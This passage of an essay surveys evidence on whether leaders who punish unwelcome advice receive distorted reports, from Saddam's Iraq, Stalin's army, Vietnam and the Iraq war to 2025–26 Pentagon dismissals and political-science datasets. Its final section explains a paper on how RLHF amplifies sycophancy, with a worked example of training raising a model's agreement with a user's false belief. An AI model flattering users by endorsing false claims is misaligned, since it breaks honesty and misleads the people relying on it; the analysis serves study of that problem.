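Some of these people plainly knew that what they told Saddam was false. The project's researchers recount in the NZ Herald that officials assured him they could easily complete technical work that was beyond Iraq's abilities, and faked plans and designs when he asked about progress. The researchers also describe a 1982 meeting, at a low point in Iraq's war with Iran, where Saddam asked his ministers for candid advice. The health minister, Riyadh Ibrahim, suggested that he step down until peace came, and Saddam had him killed. The regime said it executed Ibrahim for importing a medicine that harmed patients.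 Whichever reason is true, the other ministers had seen a colleague killed after giving honest advice.

General Raad Hamdani, who commanded a corps of the elite Republican Guard, was one of the few who proposed an alternative to Saddam's plan. He wanted to fight in the cities, where the invaders' technology would help them less. By his own account, he objected to the plan and learned that nobody could change it because Saddam had already signed it. Hamdani kept his command, so candour was not always punished, but his objection achieved nothing. The American researchers doubt that his plan would have changed the outcome, though the invaders would probably have suffered more casualties.

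Captured generals had good reason to tell Americans that they had known better and been too frightened to speak. Documents written before the war avoid that problem, but they show only what an officer reported, not what he thought. Some false reports may have been honest mistakes. Party officials in the cities along the Euphrates reported that attacks by the Fedayeen, a militia loyal to Saddam, were a great success. The American division nearby had screened off those cities and rarely entered them, so officials inside could easily have thought the militia had driven the division away. A Defense Department summary, *New Report Provides Insights into Saddam Hussein Regime* (2006), says the regime divided up information so strictly that nobody, including Saddam, understood the whole situation.

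Saddam might have misjudged the invasion even with honest reports. He thought that a coup was the greatest danger and that the Americans would not accept the casualties of a march on Baghdad. To prevent coups, he restricted training, limited social contact between senior officers and chose commanders for their family ties. Egorov and Sonin's model predicts such a preference for loyalty over competence. In Iraq, this preference left fewer commanders who could recognise bad news, whether or not they dared to report it.

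### The Red Army before and after the purges

In 1937 and 1938 Stalin killed three of the Red Army's five marshals, removed thirteen of its fifteen army commanders and dismissed tens of thousands of other officers. When he attacked Finland in November 1939, his much larger army suffered several times as many casualties as the Finns. An article on the law and security website Just Security links these losses to the purges, which removed experienced commanders, destroyed the network of officers who understood the army's most advanced doctrine, and left the survivors afraid to act without orders.

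Stalin purged the army to eliminate possible rivals, not to punish particular reports, though the episode is often told as a story about silenced advisers. The army lost experience and initiative, but neither loss is an example of false reporting. At least one senior officer did give unwelcome advice about Finland. Boris Shaposhnikov, chief of the General Staff, planned for a hard war that would need large forces, according to the memoirs of his subordinate Aleksandr Vasilevsky. Stalin rejected the plan in favour of one that promised a quicker victory. He replaced Shaposhnikov after the war, though he conceded that Shaposhnikov had been right.

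The German invasion of June 1941 provides better evidence of distortion. In March, General Filipp Golikov, the head of Soviet military intelligence, sent Stalin a report that set out several possible German plans of attack, including one close to the actual plan. But he concluded that talk of war that spring was probably disinformation spread by British or even German intelligence. By then Stalin had dismissed Golikov's immediate predecessor and had several earlier heads of the service shot. The Soviet historian Viktor Anfilov later asked Golikov why his conclusion contradicted his evidence. By Anfilov's account, Golikov replied that he had been afraid of Stalin and had fitted his conclusions to Stalin's opinion.

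Such admissions are rare, but Golikov made his more than twenty years later, when it was convenient to blame Stalin, who was dead. The report itself is harder to dispute. Golikov neither hid nor invented evidence, and a reader who ignored his conclusion could have learned a good deal from the rest. Stalin also received warnings that nobody had softened. Days before the invasion, the head of state security forwarded a report from a source in the German air ministry that preparations for the attack were complete, and Stalin wrote an obscene dismissal on it. Golikov's slanted conclusion made it easier for Stalin to keep his opinion, but a franker report might not have changed it.

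### Johnson's chiefs and Vietnam

President Lyndon Johnson's Joint Chiefs of Staff risked much less, mainly their influence and the president's goodwill. In *Dereliction of Duty* (1997), the historian and army officer H. R. McMaster argues that they nevertheless failed to tell Johnson and Congress plainly what they thought of his strategy in Vietnam. Between the summer of 1964 and July 1965, Johnson moved from a single reprisal raid to sustained bombing and then to a ground war. McMaster used declassified files, notes of meetings and the chiefs' papers to compare what they thought of each step with what they advised.

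Several of the Joint Chiefs of Staff doubted that gradually heavier bombing would make North Vietnam give way. After visiting South Vietnam in March 1965, General Harold Johnson, the head of the Army, thought winning could take 500,000 troops and five years. Yet the chiefs usually recommended the next step without insisting that the whole approach would fail. When President Lyndon Johnson announced 50,000 more troops in July, they didn't tell Congress how many more they expected the war to need. The president wanted agreement from his advisers, partly to protect his domestic programme from a debate about the war.

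McMaster attributes this partly to the chiefs themselves, as well as to pressure from above. The services disagreed about how to fight, so the chiefs had trouble offering a joint alternative. The chiefs also hoped that once the country was committed, the president would have to lift his limits on the war. An adviser who endorses an inadequate first step because he expects it to force a second is withholding information to get his own way rather than to please the principal.

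The one vivid account of President Johnson punishing the Joint Chiefs for their advice comes from Charles Cooper, then a Marine major. Cooper held up the map at a meeting in November 1965 where the chiefs proposed much heavier attacks on North Vietnam, including mining its main harbour. He recalled Johnson screaming obscenities at them. The account relies on Cooper's memory alone and was published about three decades later.

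Leslie Gelb and Richard Betts interpret the same decisions very differently in *The Irony of Vietnam* (1979), arguing that the decision-making system worked even though the policy failed. In their account, pessimistic estimates reached successive presidents, who largely understood that the odds were poor. The presidents still did what seemed necessary to avoid losing because they thought defeat would be worse than a long stalemate.

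According to notes of a White House meeting on 22 July 1965, General Wallace Greene, the head of the Marines, told President Johnson that the war in Vietnam would take five years and 500,000 troops. George Ball, the Under Secretary of State, had been writing memoranda against escalation since the previous autumn, and he stayed in office for another year after the meeting. Johnson escalated the war after hearing both Greene's unwelcome estimate and Ball's objections.

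McMaster's argument therefore applies more strongly to Congress than to the president. Johnson knew roughly what his generals expected, while the legislators who had to fund the war did not. Candid advice can also be wrong, as Greene's forecast was. By the end of 1968 the United States had more than 500,000 troops in Vietnam and was no closer to winning.

### Shinseki's estimate for Iraq

On 25 February 2003, less than a month before the invasion of Iraq, Senator Carl Levin asked General Eric Shinseki, the Army's chief of staff, how many troops an occupation would need. Shinseki, who had commanded NATO's force in Bosnia, said "several hundred thousand soldiers". Two days later the deputy defence secretary, Paul Wolfowitz, told another committee that such estimates were "wildly off the mark".

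Shinseki retired in June 2003 at the end of a normal four-year term. Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld did not fire him for this answer, though many people remember it that way. In the spring of 2002, newspapers had named Rumsfeld's choice to succeed Shinseki. That weakened Shinseki's position, but it can't have been a response to testimony he gave ten months later. The two men had already clashed over the Army's future. The penalty that clearly followed the testimony was that his civilian superiors contradicted him in public.

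The mistaken version may still have affected other officers, because anyone who believed that Rumsfeld had fired Shinseki for an honest estimate had as much reason to keep quiet as if it were true. No one knows how many officers kept quiet for that reason.

It is also uncertain whether Shinseki was right that Iraq would require several hundred thousand soldiers after the invasion. General John Abizaid, who commanded American forces in the region, told the Senate in 2006 that Shinseki had been right to want more American, allied and Iraqi forces available at that stage. But the United States never sent several hundred thousand soldiers, so his estimate was not tested. Violence fell sharply from 2007 with about 170,000, but by then Iraq's own forces had grown and many Sunni tribes had changed sides, so the decline does not show that 170,000 would have been enough earlier.

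### Dismissal as a tool of civilian control

A leader who never dismissed a general, for fear of discouraging candour, would lose control of the armed forces. Abraham Lincoln's removal of General George McClellan in November 1862 is the standard American example. McClellan repeatedly overestimated the enemy's strength and used his estimates to justify delays and requests for reinforcements. In June 1862 he reported that the Confederates defending Richmond might have 200,000 men, when they had fewer than half that number. He seems to have believed his figures, so by the definition used here he was mistaken rather than dishonest, but Lincoln had good reason to replace him either way.

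Lincoln did not punish McClellan for his political advice. In July 1862 McClellan handed Lincoln a letter urging him not to make the war a fight against slavery. Lincoln read it, said little, ignored the advice and left him in command for four more months. He removed McClellan after the general failed to pursue the Confederate army following the battle of Antietam.

President Truman showed similar patience with General Douglas MacArthur until MacArthur's objections became public. In October 1950 MacArthur assured Truman that China was unlikely to enter the Korean War. China entered within weeks, but Truman kept him in command. In December Truman ordered officials and commanders to clear public statements on policy in advance. MacArthur nevertheless issued a statement in March 1951 that undercut a planned peace approach, and his letter criticising Truman's strategy reached the House of Representatives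 in April. Truman relieved him within days, with the agreement of the Joint Chiefs. MacArthur came home to parades and addressed Congress, so other generals could see that dismissal need not ruin them. In Kedziora and Stone's model, honest judgement requires that safety.

Feaver argues in *Armed Servants* that civilians have a right to be wrong, which is the principle behind such dismissals. Officers may know more about war, but voters hold elected leaders responsible for deciding which risks to take. An officer who obstructs a bad decision takes that choice away from those leaders.

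Jim Golby and Mara Karlin (2018) see a subtler form of obstruction in the phrase "best military advice", which American officers often use. They argue that it encourages officers to advocate a preferred option and suggests that civilians should not question it. A president who hears one "best" option may not learn what the others would require or what the officers assumed. Civilians who object to this practice are trying to get more information, but an officer whose recommendation they reject may feel punished for candour.

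Eliot Cohen's *Supreme Command* (2002) argues that statesmen and generals should have an "unequal dialogue", in which both speak bluntly and repeatedly but the civilian decides. One of Cohen's examples is Winston Churchill, who removed Generals Wavell and Auchinleck from command in the Middle East but gave each a high post in India. Churchill also kept General Alan Brooke, who argued with him constantly, as his chief military adviser until the end of the war. Defense One's *Don't let the 'unequal dialogue' become a partisan one* says that civilians should listen closely without deferring, and that they need to state the reason when they fire generals.

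A leader's stated reason for punishing an officer may not be the real one. Almost any rule about conduct can be used to punish opinions, because a leader can enforce it selectively. Truman probably would not have dismissed a general for praising his policy without permission. A useful test is whether the officer could have given the same advice safely in some other way. MacArthur could, since he had sent his objections to the Joint Chiefs for months and kept his command. Shinseki had less choice, because the Senate Armed Services Committee has senior officers promise before confirmation that they will give their personal views when asked. He could have avoided Wolfowitz's rebuke only by evading the question or giving a lower number.

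### The American dismissals of 2025 and 2026

The Just Security article lists 25 senior officers whom President Trump's administration removed, replaced or pushed into early retirement between January 2025 and June 2026. It accepts that the president and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had the legal authority but says they explained little. The first large group, which left in February 2025, included General CQ Brown, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, and Admiral Lisa Franchetti, head of the Navy. Hegseth thanked Brown as a "thoughtful adviser", but in a book written before he took office, Hegseth had accused Brown of building his career on "the radical positions of left-wing politicians", as Military Times' *Trump fires Joint Chiefs chairman, Navy head in DOD leadership purge* (2025) reports.

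Hegseth has defended the removals in general terms. In September 2026 he said that the Pentagon had eliminated roughly one in five generals and admirals through firings or cuts to posts, according to CBS News' *Hegseth says generals who "clung to the woke department ... no longer work here"* (2026). Brooks, De Bruin and McLauchlin, in *How Hegseth's Ideological Transformation Has Damaged the U.S. Military*, put those whom he claims to have fired or forced out at a tenth. The total is uncertain. In December neither Hegseth's office nor the services would discuss progress towards his 20% target, as Myers (2026) reports in *Is the Defense Department really cutting 20% of its generals?*

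The removal of Lieutenant General Jeffrey Kruse, director of the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), most resembles punishment for a report. In June 2025 American aircraft bombed three Iranian nuclear sites, and Trump said that they had "completely and fully obliterated" Iran's programme. A preliminary DIA assessment, leaked to the press, found that the strikes had set the programme back by only a few months. Trump rejected it. Hegseth fired Kruse in August, according to the Associated Press story *Hegseth fires head of Defense Intelligence Agency* (Military Times, 2025).

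Kruse's dismissal came about two months after the unwelcome assessment, but whether the assessment caused it is less clear. ABC News' *DIA chief who oversaw initial Iran bombing assessment steps down* (2025) reports that the Pentagon declined to say whether Kruse had been forced out, or why. Newser's *Hegseth Fires Top Pentagon Intelligence Official* (2025) reports that officials spoke of a "loss of confidence", which could cover many reasons. A statement from Senator Mark Warner's office (2025) linked the two events, but Warner is a Democratic critic of the administration and was inferring the cause from their order.

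Trump's public anger supports that inference, as does his decision earlier that month to fire the official in charge of employment statistics after a weak jobs report. But Hegseth fired two admirals on the same day without any known dispute over a report, and by April 2026 he had fired five sitting members of the Joint Chiefs in about a year. Because so many senior officers lost their jobs without a known unwelcome report, it is less clear that Kruse was fired for the one he oversaw. He may also have been fired over the leak, although no account says he was responsible for it.

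Hegseth dismissed General Randy George, the Army's chief of staff, in a brief phone call in April 2026 and gave no reason. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the Pentagon, fears of a disrupted war effort* reports that two weeks into that year's war with Iran, George had warned visiting lawmakers that the United States was using up munitions faster than it could replace them. Trump denied there was a shortage. The article doesn't say that the warning led to the dismissal. It also quotes the Air Force secretary, Troy Meink, who had raised similar concerns in public a month earlier and was still in office. Meink is a civilian appointee, so the comparison is imperfect, but it counts against assuming that the warning explains George's removal.

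Lieutenant General Brett Sylvia's case differs because an official accused him of misconduct within hours of his removal. Hegseth removed him as chief planner on the Joint Chiefs' staff in October 2026. Officials at first gave no reason, but an unnamed official then said that Sylvia was under investigation for passing classified information about the wars in Iran and Ukraine to journalists, and had failed three polygraph tests. The Pentagon referred the matter to the Justice Department, according to *Pentagon accuses newly fired general of leaking sensitive information to the media* (2026), an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times. Cook (2026) reports in *Hegseth fires top military planner* that a source told ABC News the cause was a lack of confidence. Sylvia's predecessor had left a year earlier after reportedly clashing with Hegseth for months.

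Rosciglione (2026) reported in *Pentagon Pete's Secret Plot Against Top General Exposed* that in mid-November the military was preparing criminal charges against Sylvia. An accusation and a failed polygraph don't establish guilt. If a court finds that he leaked secrets, his would be the clearest case here of punishment for conduct, because he could have kept his opinions and his job by not sharing classified information.

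| Officer | What may have brought the penalty | Could the officer have said the same thing safely? |
|---|---|---|
| MacArthur | Public defiance, as Truman stated | Yes, in private messages to Washington |
| Shinseki | An answer to a senator, which his superiors publicly contradicted | Not without evading the question |
| Kruse | Possibly his agency's assessment; no official reason | No, if the assessment was the cause |
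| George | Unknown; no official reason | Unknown |
| Sylvia | Alleged leaking of classified information | Yes, if the allegation is true and complete |

Blocked promotions are another possible penalty. In November 2026 eight Democratic senators wrote to Hegseth about reports that his office had blocked officers' promotions over their perceived views or actions they had taken as part of their duties. The letter appears in *Pete Hegseth Ordered to Explain Why Internet Searches Were Launched* (2026), published by the celebrity news site RadarOnline. Pentagon staff reportedly searched for signs that officers had supported diversity programmes or vaccination. The Pentagon's spokesman said advancement is based on merit. If the reports are accurate, officers were penalized for carrying out an earlier administration's policies. An officer giving advice would then have to consider how future principals,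 as well as the present one, will judge it.

Critics have predicted since the first dismissals that officers would stop speaking frankly. Senator Jack Reed warned in February 2025 of a "chilling message", and the Defense One article predicted that some officers would keep quiet and others would retire early. Admiral William McRaven, a former head of special operations, said that the risk of miscalculation would grow if senior officers hesitated to give advice. These predictions fit the models, especially where leaders give no reason for a dismissal and colleagues have to guess, but they are not evidence that any officer has changed a report.

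There is little public evidence of a change. Nancy Lacore, one of the admirals Hegseth fired in August 2025, won a seat in Congress in November 2026. The Daily Beast's *Hegseth Brutally Taken Down by Navy Chief He Fired* quotes her as saying that politically motivated leaders "may be giving him only advice that he wants to hear". She had been out of the Pentagon for more than a year and was voicing a suspicion.

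There is also a small sign that the military kept producing estimates unwelcome to the administration. According to Daily Sabah's *US defense chief fires senior general over alleged classified leaks*, Reuters reported in October 2026 on an internal military analysis that put the price of replacing munitions used against Iran at more than $29 billion. The report doesn't show whether the estimate reached Hegseth or whether the first draft had been higher.

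### Missing cases and ignored advice

Historians choose most of these cases because something went badly wrong, which can make disaster seem more common under leaders who punish unwelcome advice even when it is not. Suppose leaders punish such advice in 60 of 100 wars, and 20% of wars end in disaster whether or not leaders punish it. Twelve of the 20 disasters then occur under leaders who punish. Disasters lead to inquiries, memoirs and captured files, so researchers find evidence of the punishment in 90% of those 12 cases. Few people investigate successes, so researchers find it in only 20% of the other 48. The published record would show punished advisers in 54% of disasters and 12% of successes, although in this example punishment made no difference to the outcome.

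Honest advice that a leader ignored can disappear from the record. Officials often give their frankest advice in conversation to keep it out of the files. If Johnson's aide had not taken notes on 22 July 1965, Greene's warning might survive only as a retired general's claim that he had spoken up. A researcher who finds no written objection can't tell whether the adviser agreed, kept quiet, or objected and was ignored.

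Leaders who punish bad news also differ from other leaders in ways that affect how wars go. Saddam and Stalin both feared coups, promoted people for loyalty and restricted what officers could know or decide. Any of these could have damaged their armies even if every report had been honest. By 1943, though, Stalin's army was winning complex battles under commanders such as Konstantin Rokossovsky, whom he had imprisoned during the purges. Stalin could still have any of them shot, but other things had changed, including their experience, their equipment and his willingness to listen to them. It is impossible to tell from the history of one army how much each change contributed.

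## Military data sets and surveys

Political scientists have also looked beyond single armies to compare many countries, recording how each leader received advice and how the country's crises and wars ended. They have to use proxies for fear and honesty that an outsider can count, and the value of each comparison depends on how good those proxies are.

### Who can reach the leader

Jost (2024), in *Bureaucracies at War*, argues that leaders start crises they go on to lose partly because of the rules by which diplomats, defence officials and intelligence officers get information to them. He classifies these rules by whether officials can easily reach the leader and whether they can see and challenge what other departments report. "Integrated" institutions allow both, as when a national security council brings the departments together and they share their reports beforehand. "Siloed" institutions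 give each department access to the leader but keep the departments apart, so nobody checks their claims. "Fragmented" institutions keep officials out of the decision, which also gives them little reason to gather information. A fourth, "dictatorial" type is so rare that Jost spends little time on it, according to Mastro's review of the book, *Uncertainty and Miscalculation in Foreign Policy Decision-Making* (2025).

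Jost's data cover 152 countries from 1946 to 2015. He treats a crisis as a sign of miscalculation if the country that started it failed to achieve its goals. By his count, more than half of the crises that states have started since the Second World War ended this way. Countries with integrated institutions achieved their goals more often than the rest. Mastro thinks the most important result is that the design of these institutions is a better predictor of how leaders fare in crises than regime type is.

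A leader can fail without having miscalculated. Suppose a leader correctly judges that a confrontation has a 40% chance of success, and values success at 10 and failure at −5. The expected value is 1, so starting the crisis is reasonable, even though 60% of such crises will fail. Now suppose another leader with the same payoffs also believes the chance is 40%, but only because advisers have exaggerated it from 30%. The true expected value is −0.5, so this leader should have stayed out. The two leaders' failure rates differ by only ten percentage points, and a bolder leader with perfect information could easily fail as often as the misled one.

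Jost's doctoral dissertation, *Decision by Design* (2018), used an earlier version of the data, with 857 decision-making and coordinating bodies and 5,339 leaders, ministers and senior intelligence advisers. Jost found that countries with stronger institutions got into fewer crises. This fits the later result if well-informed leaders avoid confrontations they would have lost, but Jost argued instead that governments that share information well internally also send clearer signals to their rivals.

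Punishment is central to Jost's theory, but mainly as something officials do to leaders. A well-informed official can contradict a leader in public or, in some countries, help to overthrow one. Jost calls this "bureaucratic threat" and measures it in the book. Leaders who feel it tend to accept worse information in exchange for safety. Jost infers officials' fear of the leader rather than measuring it. He argues that officials who are shut out lose expertise and become less willing to speak candidly, but he classifies institutions by access and sharing, not by what happened to officials who objected. Integrated institutions could work well simply because departments catch each other's mistakes.

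Leaders also choose their institutions, which makes cause and effect harder to separate. A leader who fears a plot may keep officials at a distance, appoint loyal but less competent people, and start a quarrel abroad to gain support at home. The resulting crisis may go badly because of the leader's insecurity, even if every official reports honestly.

Mastro also objects that officials are often as uncertain as the leader and disagree about what the evidence means, whereas the book's case studies suggest that leaders could have avoided mistakes by using what their officials already knew. A leader may also fit an accurate report to an existing belief. In either case, more honest reporting would improve the result less than the theory implies.

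### Coup-proofing and defeat

*Civil-military Pathologies and Defeat in War* (Narang and Talmadge, 2018) examines whether countries win their wars. Earlier researchers often judged relations between governments and armies by whether there had been a recent coup. By that standard, the United States and Iraq were alike when they fought in 1991, since neither had had one. Iraq had not had one because Saddam Hussein had purged the officers who might have attempted it.

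Narang and Talmadge instead answered thirteen questions about each country at war, according to Chicago Policy Review's *Healthy Civilian-Military Affairs*. They recorded, for example, whether the army had repressed dissent in the previous five years, whether an intelligence service watched the officers, and whether leaders and officers had a regular forum for exchanging information. Militaries that excluded officers for reasons other than merit, such as ethnicity or ideology, were about three times as likely to lose as others. Militaries that played a large part in domestic administration lost at nearly three times the rate of others. Ideological training and paramilitary forces made no significant difference.

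These are large effects. Narang and Talmadge report that coup-proofing (measures that protect a regime from its own army) and a large internal role for the military are both associated with a lower chance of victory, even after controlling for regime type and material strength. The exact ratio for excluded officers is less certain because it may rest on few cases. Chicago Policy Review adds that every military that discriminated in this way lost within six months, and such uniform results often come from small samples.

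None of this measures how leaders responded to advice or how honest the advice was. An army that rejects good officers for their ethnicity will have worse commanders and may lose for that reason alone. The question about a regular forum comes closest, but a forum doesn't guarantee honest advice, since Saddam also met his generals and they applauded his plan.

### What advisers told American presidents

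Jost has also studied advice itself, with Joshua Kertzer, Eric Min and Robert Schub. They collected records of 2,685 meetings in which American presidents from Truman to Reagan discussed foreign policy between 1947 and 1988. About 29% were formal meetings of the National Security Council and the rest were informal. The researchers divided the records into 104,504 statements by 1,134 people.

The researchers wanted to know whether hawks, who are readier to use force, gave different advice from doves. Judging people by what they said in the meetings would have made the argument circular, so the researchers estimated hawkishness from biographical details. In Cold War surveys, members of the American foreign-policy elite had answered fifteen questions about the use of force. The surveys also recorded their party, education, and military and diplomatic experience. The researchers used this data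 to build a statistical model of which backgrounds went with hawkish answers, then used the model to score everyone in the meetings.

Advisers at the 80th percentile of hawkishness were 72% more likely than those at the 20th to recommend force or other coercion. Hawks talked more about threats and military strength, while doves talked more about diplomacy and the adversary's interests. Holding other factors constant, the model predicts more than three times as many conflictual decisions towards adversaries when the advisers who speak are as hawkish as possible as when they are as dovish as possible. The president's own hawkishness score had no consistent relationship with the decisions, though eight presidents are too few to settle the question.

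These results support the view that advice can be one-sided even when advisers are not afraid to speak honestly. A former combat officer and a career diplomat can read the same cable, tell the president exactly what they think, and recommend opposite policies. If the officer turns out to have been too optimistic about a war, people may suspect him of flattering a president who wanted one, even though he would have said the same to a president who did not.

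The meetings also involved real discussion. In a sample of 258 meetings, presidents asked for information or opinions in about a third of their statements, and 64% of the meetings included some debate. About 15% of advisers' statements expressed disagreement, but this figure does not measure unwelcome advice. The researchers counted disagreement with anyone present, including when an adviser defended the president's opinion against a colleague.

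Fear could still have affected what these advisers said. For example, three advisers' honest support for a strike might be 2, 5 and 8 on a scale from 0 to 10, while the president's is 9. If each adviser moves a third of the way towards the president, they report about 4.3, 6.3 and 8.3. Every report is distorted, the dove's most of all, but biography would still predict advice because the hawk still sounds more hawkish than the dove. A researcher would need to know the honest figures to notice the distortion, and a score based on someone's career doesn't provide them.

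Records of meetings also omit people who were not invited. Johnson excluded his vice president, Hubert Humphrey, from discussions of Vietnam in 1965 after Humphrey opposed escalation. The researchers partly addressed this by repeating their analysis using only senior officials who belong to the National Security Council, and the results held. But permanent members can also learn from Humphrey's exclusion not to disagree. The researchers treat safety from retribution as a condition for their theory but did not measure it, and they expect the theory to apply less well where leaders can punish disagreement severely and arbitrarily.

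### What each department told them in crises

In separate work, Schub examined 61 occasions between the Eisenhower and Carter administrations when a president considered using force. He used 5,404 statements by 176 people, taken from memoranda to the president and from meetings the president attended. He classified 475 passages by hand and used them to train a computer program to identify whether a text was mainly about an opponent's military forces or its politics, including support for its leader and its willingness to endure a war. The program's classifications matched his 88% of the time.

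State Department officials said more about politics, while defence officials and the Joint Chiefs said more about forces. State officials also expressed more uncertainty. Words such as "possibility" and "approximately" made up 5.6% of what they said, compared with 5.0% for officials from other departments.

Schub's evidence suggests that advisers' cautious language mostly reflected the subject they were discussing, not fear of blame. Advisers from every department tended to be less certain when they discussed politics, which is harder to observe than tanks. The gap in certainty between the State Department and the others was also very small on purely military questions and grew as the subject became more political. An adviser who says that something is only possible is harder to blame later, but diplomats who were just protecting themselves would presumably have hedged on military questions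 as well.

Schub found little sign in these crises of the old rule that officials' positions depend on the department they work for, which would have diplomats favouring talks and Pentagon officials favouring force. The Pentagon's civilians took the more aggressive position in 30% of cases and State Department officials in 25%, and in the rest there was no substantial difference.

Schub argues that presidents' ability to choose, watch and dismiss their advisers deters the advisers from slanting advice to suit their departments, provided the penalties are not so severe that advisers stop talking. Feaver's theory likewise implies that punishment can deter an officer from inflating an estimate. But advisers in both departments would also have taken similar positions if they had shaded their advice towards what the president wanted. Schub's comparison can't distinguish between these explanations,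 because he recorded neither the advisers' private opinions nor the penalties they expected.

### Generals and officers on false reports

Researchers can use surveys to ask about honesty directly. In 1974 Douglas Kinnard, a retired brigadier general who had served in Vietnam, sent a questionnaire to 173 Army generals who had held command positions there, and about two-thirds replied. He published the results in *The War Managers* (1977). His questions included some on body counts, the numbers of enemy dead that units reported and headquarters used to judge progress. Of those who replied, 61% said the counts were often inflated, and about a quarter thought them accurate within reason. Only 2% considered them a valid measure of progress.

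Even if every general who didn't reply had thought the counts sound, about 41% of all 173 would still have called them inflated. If those generals had all agreed with the majority, the share would have been about 74%.

The generals Kinnard surveyed were mostly judging other people's reports, some years later, after the war had gone badly. Soldiers could also inflate a count without lying, by counting a body twice, mistaking a dead civilian for a fighter or guessing at casualties they couldn't see. But some generals described deliberate falsehood, and one blamed the intense interest that Defense Secretary Robert McNamara and General William Westmoreland took in the figures. That comment connects the reports to what principals wanted to hear, though Kinnard didn't compare units whose commanders demanded high numbers with units whose commanders didn't. The survey is therefore evidence of widespread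 false reporting and only suggests a cause.

Leonard Wong and Stephen Gerras, two retired officers at the US Army War College, studied routine paperwork in *Lying to Ourselves* (2015). They held discussions with groups of officers, from captains to colonels, and with staff at the Pentagon. The study has no response rate and can't show what percentage of officers lie, because it was not a sample survey. Many of the officers first insisted that they were honest, then described certifying training that nobody had done or reporting whatever number would satisfy headquarters. They used terms such as "checking the box" for these practices.

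Much of this false reporting came from impossible requirements rather than anger at bad news. An earlier study by Wong had found that company commanders had to fit 297 days of compulsory training into the 256 days available each year. Even a perfectly diligent commander could complete at most 86% of it, so any report of 100% was false, and a commander who reported the truth would have had to explain an unavoidable failure.

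Senior officers had once been captains and often knew that the figures were false. Wong and Gerras found that both sides had come to treat the reports as a formality, so the officers who signed them no longer thought of them as lies. But because every unit reported 100%, superiors couldn't tell which training a particular unit had skipped.

One officer admitted falsifying how far a soldier had been from an explosion, because an accurate report would have required the unit to send someone away for a medical evaluation during a dangerous handover. He expected trouble from his superiors if he reported the truth and didn't comply, but he thought complying would put his soldiers at risk. Even if his superiors had been kinder to officers who brought bad news, his problem would have remained unless the rule had also changed.

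### Intelligence on the Islamic State

In 2015 analysts at US Central Command, which ran the American campaign against the Islamic State, complained that their superiors were making intelligence reports too optimistic. A task force of House Republicans agreed in August 2016, finding that the command's reports had been consistently more positive than events justified and more positive than other agencies' assessments. It also cited a survey in which 40% of the command's analysts who answered said they had experienced an attempt to distort or suppress intelligence in the previous year.

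The Defense Department's Inspector General, its internal watchdog, published a longer investigation in early 2017. Investigators interviewed 120 witnesses and examined the reports and the correspondence about them. They did not substantiate the most serious allegation, that senior intelligence officials had falsified intelligence, but they found that many analysts believed their superiors were distorting it. They also criticised managers for explaining changes poorly.

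The two inquiries applied different tests. Reports can be too optimistic without anyone falsifying them, for example if managers honestly trusted the field commanders' accounts more than the analysts' sources. The 40% figure includes analysts who took ordinary editing for suppression, and it leaves out analysts who didn't answer.

The Inspector General came closer than the other researchers to examining superiors' conduct and the honesty of reports together, and could compare analysts' drafts with the final versions. But that comparison reveals only changes to a draft. An analyst who believed that the command wanted good news might have softened the assessment before showing anyone a draft, in which case the two versions would match.

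### Belief, report and expected punishment

| Evidence | How leaders or superiors respond to unwelcome advice | Honesty of reports |
|---|---|---|
| Jost's cross-national data | Not measured | Not measured |
| Narang and Talmadge's wars | Not measured | Not measured |
| American meetings, 1947–1988 | Not measured | Not measured; words recorded, beliefs unknown |
| Schub's crises | Not measured | Not measured; words recorded, beliefs unknown |
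| Kinnard's generals | Only in some comments | Measured, by recollection |
| Wong and Gerras's officers | Described, not measured | Described, by admission |
| Inspector General's inquiry | Investigated at one command | Investigated at one command |

No study in this table records what a person believed, what they reported and what punishment they expected for the same report. *Bureaucratic Influence in International Politics* (Clark, Dolan and Jost, 2025) organises recent research by how centralised a government's decisions are and how leaders select officials. How leaders treat an official who disagrees is not one of its two main dimensions.

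A hypothetical result shows why the study would need all three measurements. Analysts privately give an offensive a 40% chance of success but tell their commander 60%, on average. The half who expect to suffer for bad news say 65% on average, and the other half say 55%. Expected punishment then accounts for at most 10 of the 25 points by which the frightened analysts exaggerate. The other 15 must have another cause, such as a supervisor's habits or the command's usual style. A researcher who didn't ask about punishment might attribute the whole gap to fear, and one who didn't know the private estimates couldn't rule out that the frightened analysts were covering a more promising part of the front.

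Analysts would need to be able to give their private estimates safely. An outside body could collect the estimates before each briefing and keep them from the command, much as NASA keeps pilots' reports from the regulator. Researchers can't assign harsh commanders at random, but military commanders usually change every few years for reasons unrelated to any one report, so the same analysts could give estimates under an outgoing commander and an incoming one. A single headquarters would provide only two or three commanders, who would differ in many ways besides temper, so the researchers would need dozens of headquarters to cooperate.

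## What training on approval does in theory

Researchers can only infer a commander's effect on a staff from files and surveys, but they can calculate the effect of training a language model on approval, at least in an idealised form, because the training is an explicit procedure. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) does this for one kind of answer, agreement with a false belief that the user has stated or implied.

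It is easiest to start with optimisation, the adjustment of the model towards high-scoring answers, and to take the reward model's scores as given.

### How optimisation changes the rate of agreement

In one of Shapira and colleagues' examples, a user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and says they think it can. The model can agree or correct the user. Developers train the model to maximise the average reward minus a penalty for drifting from the base policy. β sets the balance between reward and penalty, and a larger β means stronger optimisation for reward. In the ideal solution, each answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability times e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward.

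Suppose the base policy agrees with the false claim 40% of the time, and that agreement earns a reward of 1 and correction earns 0.5. At β = 2, agreement gets a weight of e², about 7.39, and correction gets e¹, about 2.72. Multiplying by the old probabilities gives 0.4 × 7.39 = 2.96 for agreement and 0.6 × 2.72 = 1.63 for correction, so agreement's share rises to about 64%. Swapping the two rewards would instead lower it to about 20%. Optimisation therefore has no inherent tendency towards agreement, and the same procedure can make a model more or less honest depending on which response earns the higher reward.

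Shapira and colleagues' Theorem 1 gives the general rule. Let g be any numerical feature of an answer, such as 1 if it agrees with a false claim and 0 if it doesn't. Then:

change in the average of g = Cov(g, e^(βr)) / Z

Z is the average of the weight e^(βr) over the base policy's answers, and is always positive. The covariance is taken over the same answers, and is positive if those with more of the feature tend to have larger weights. Training therefore raises agreement with a false claim exactly when the base policy's answers that agree with the claim tend to have larger weights than those that don't. In the example, the covariance is 1.12 and Z is 4.59, which gives the rise of 24 percentage points.

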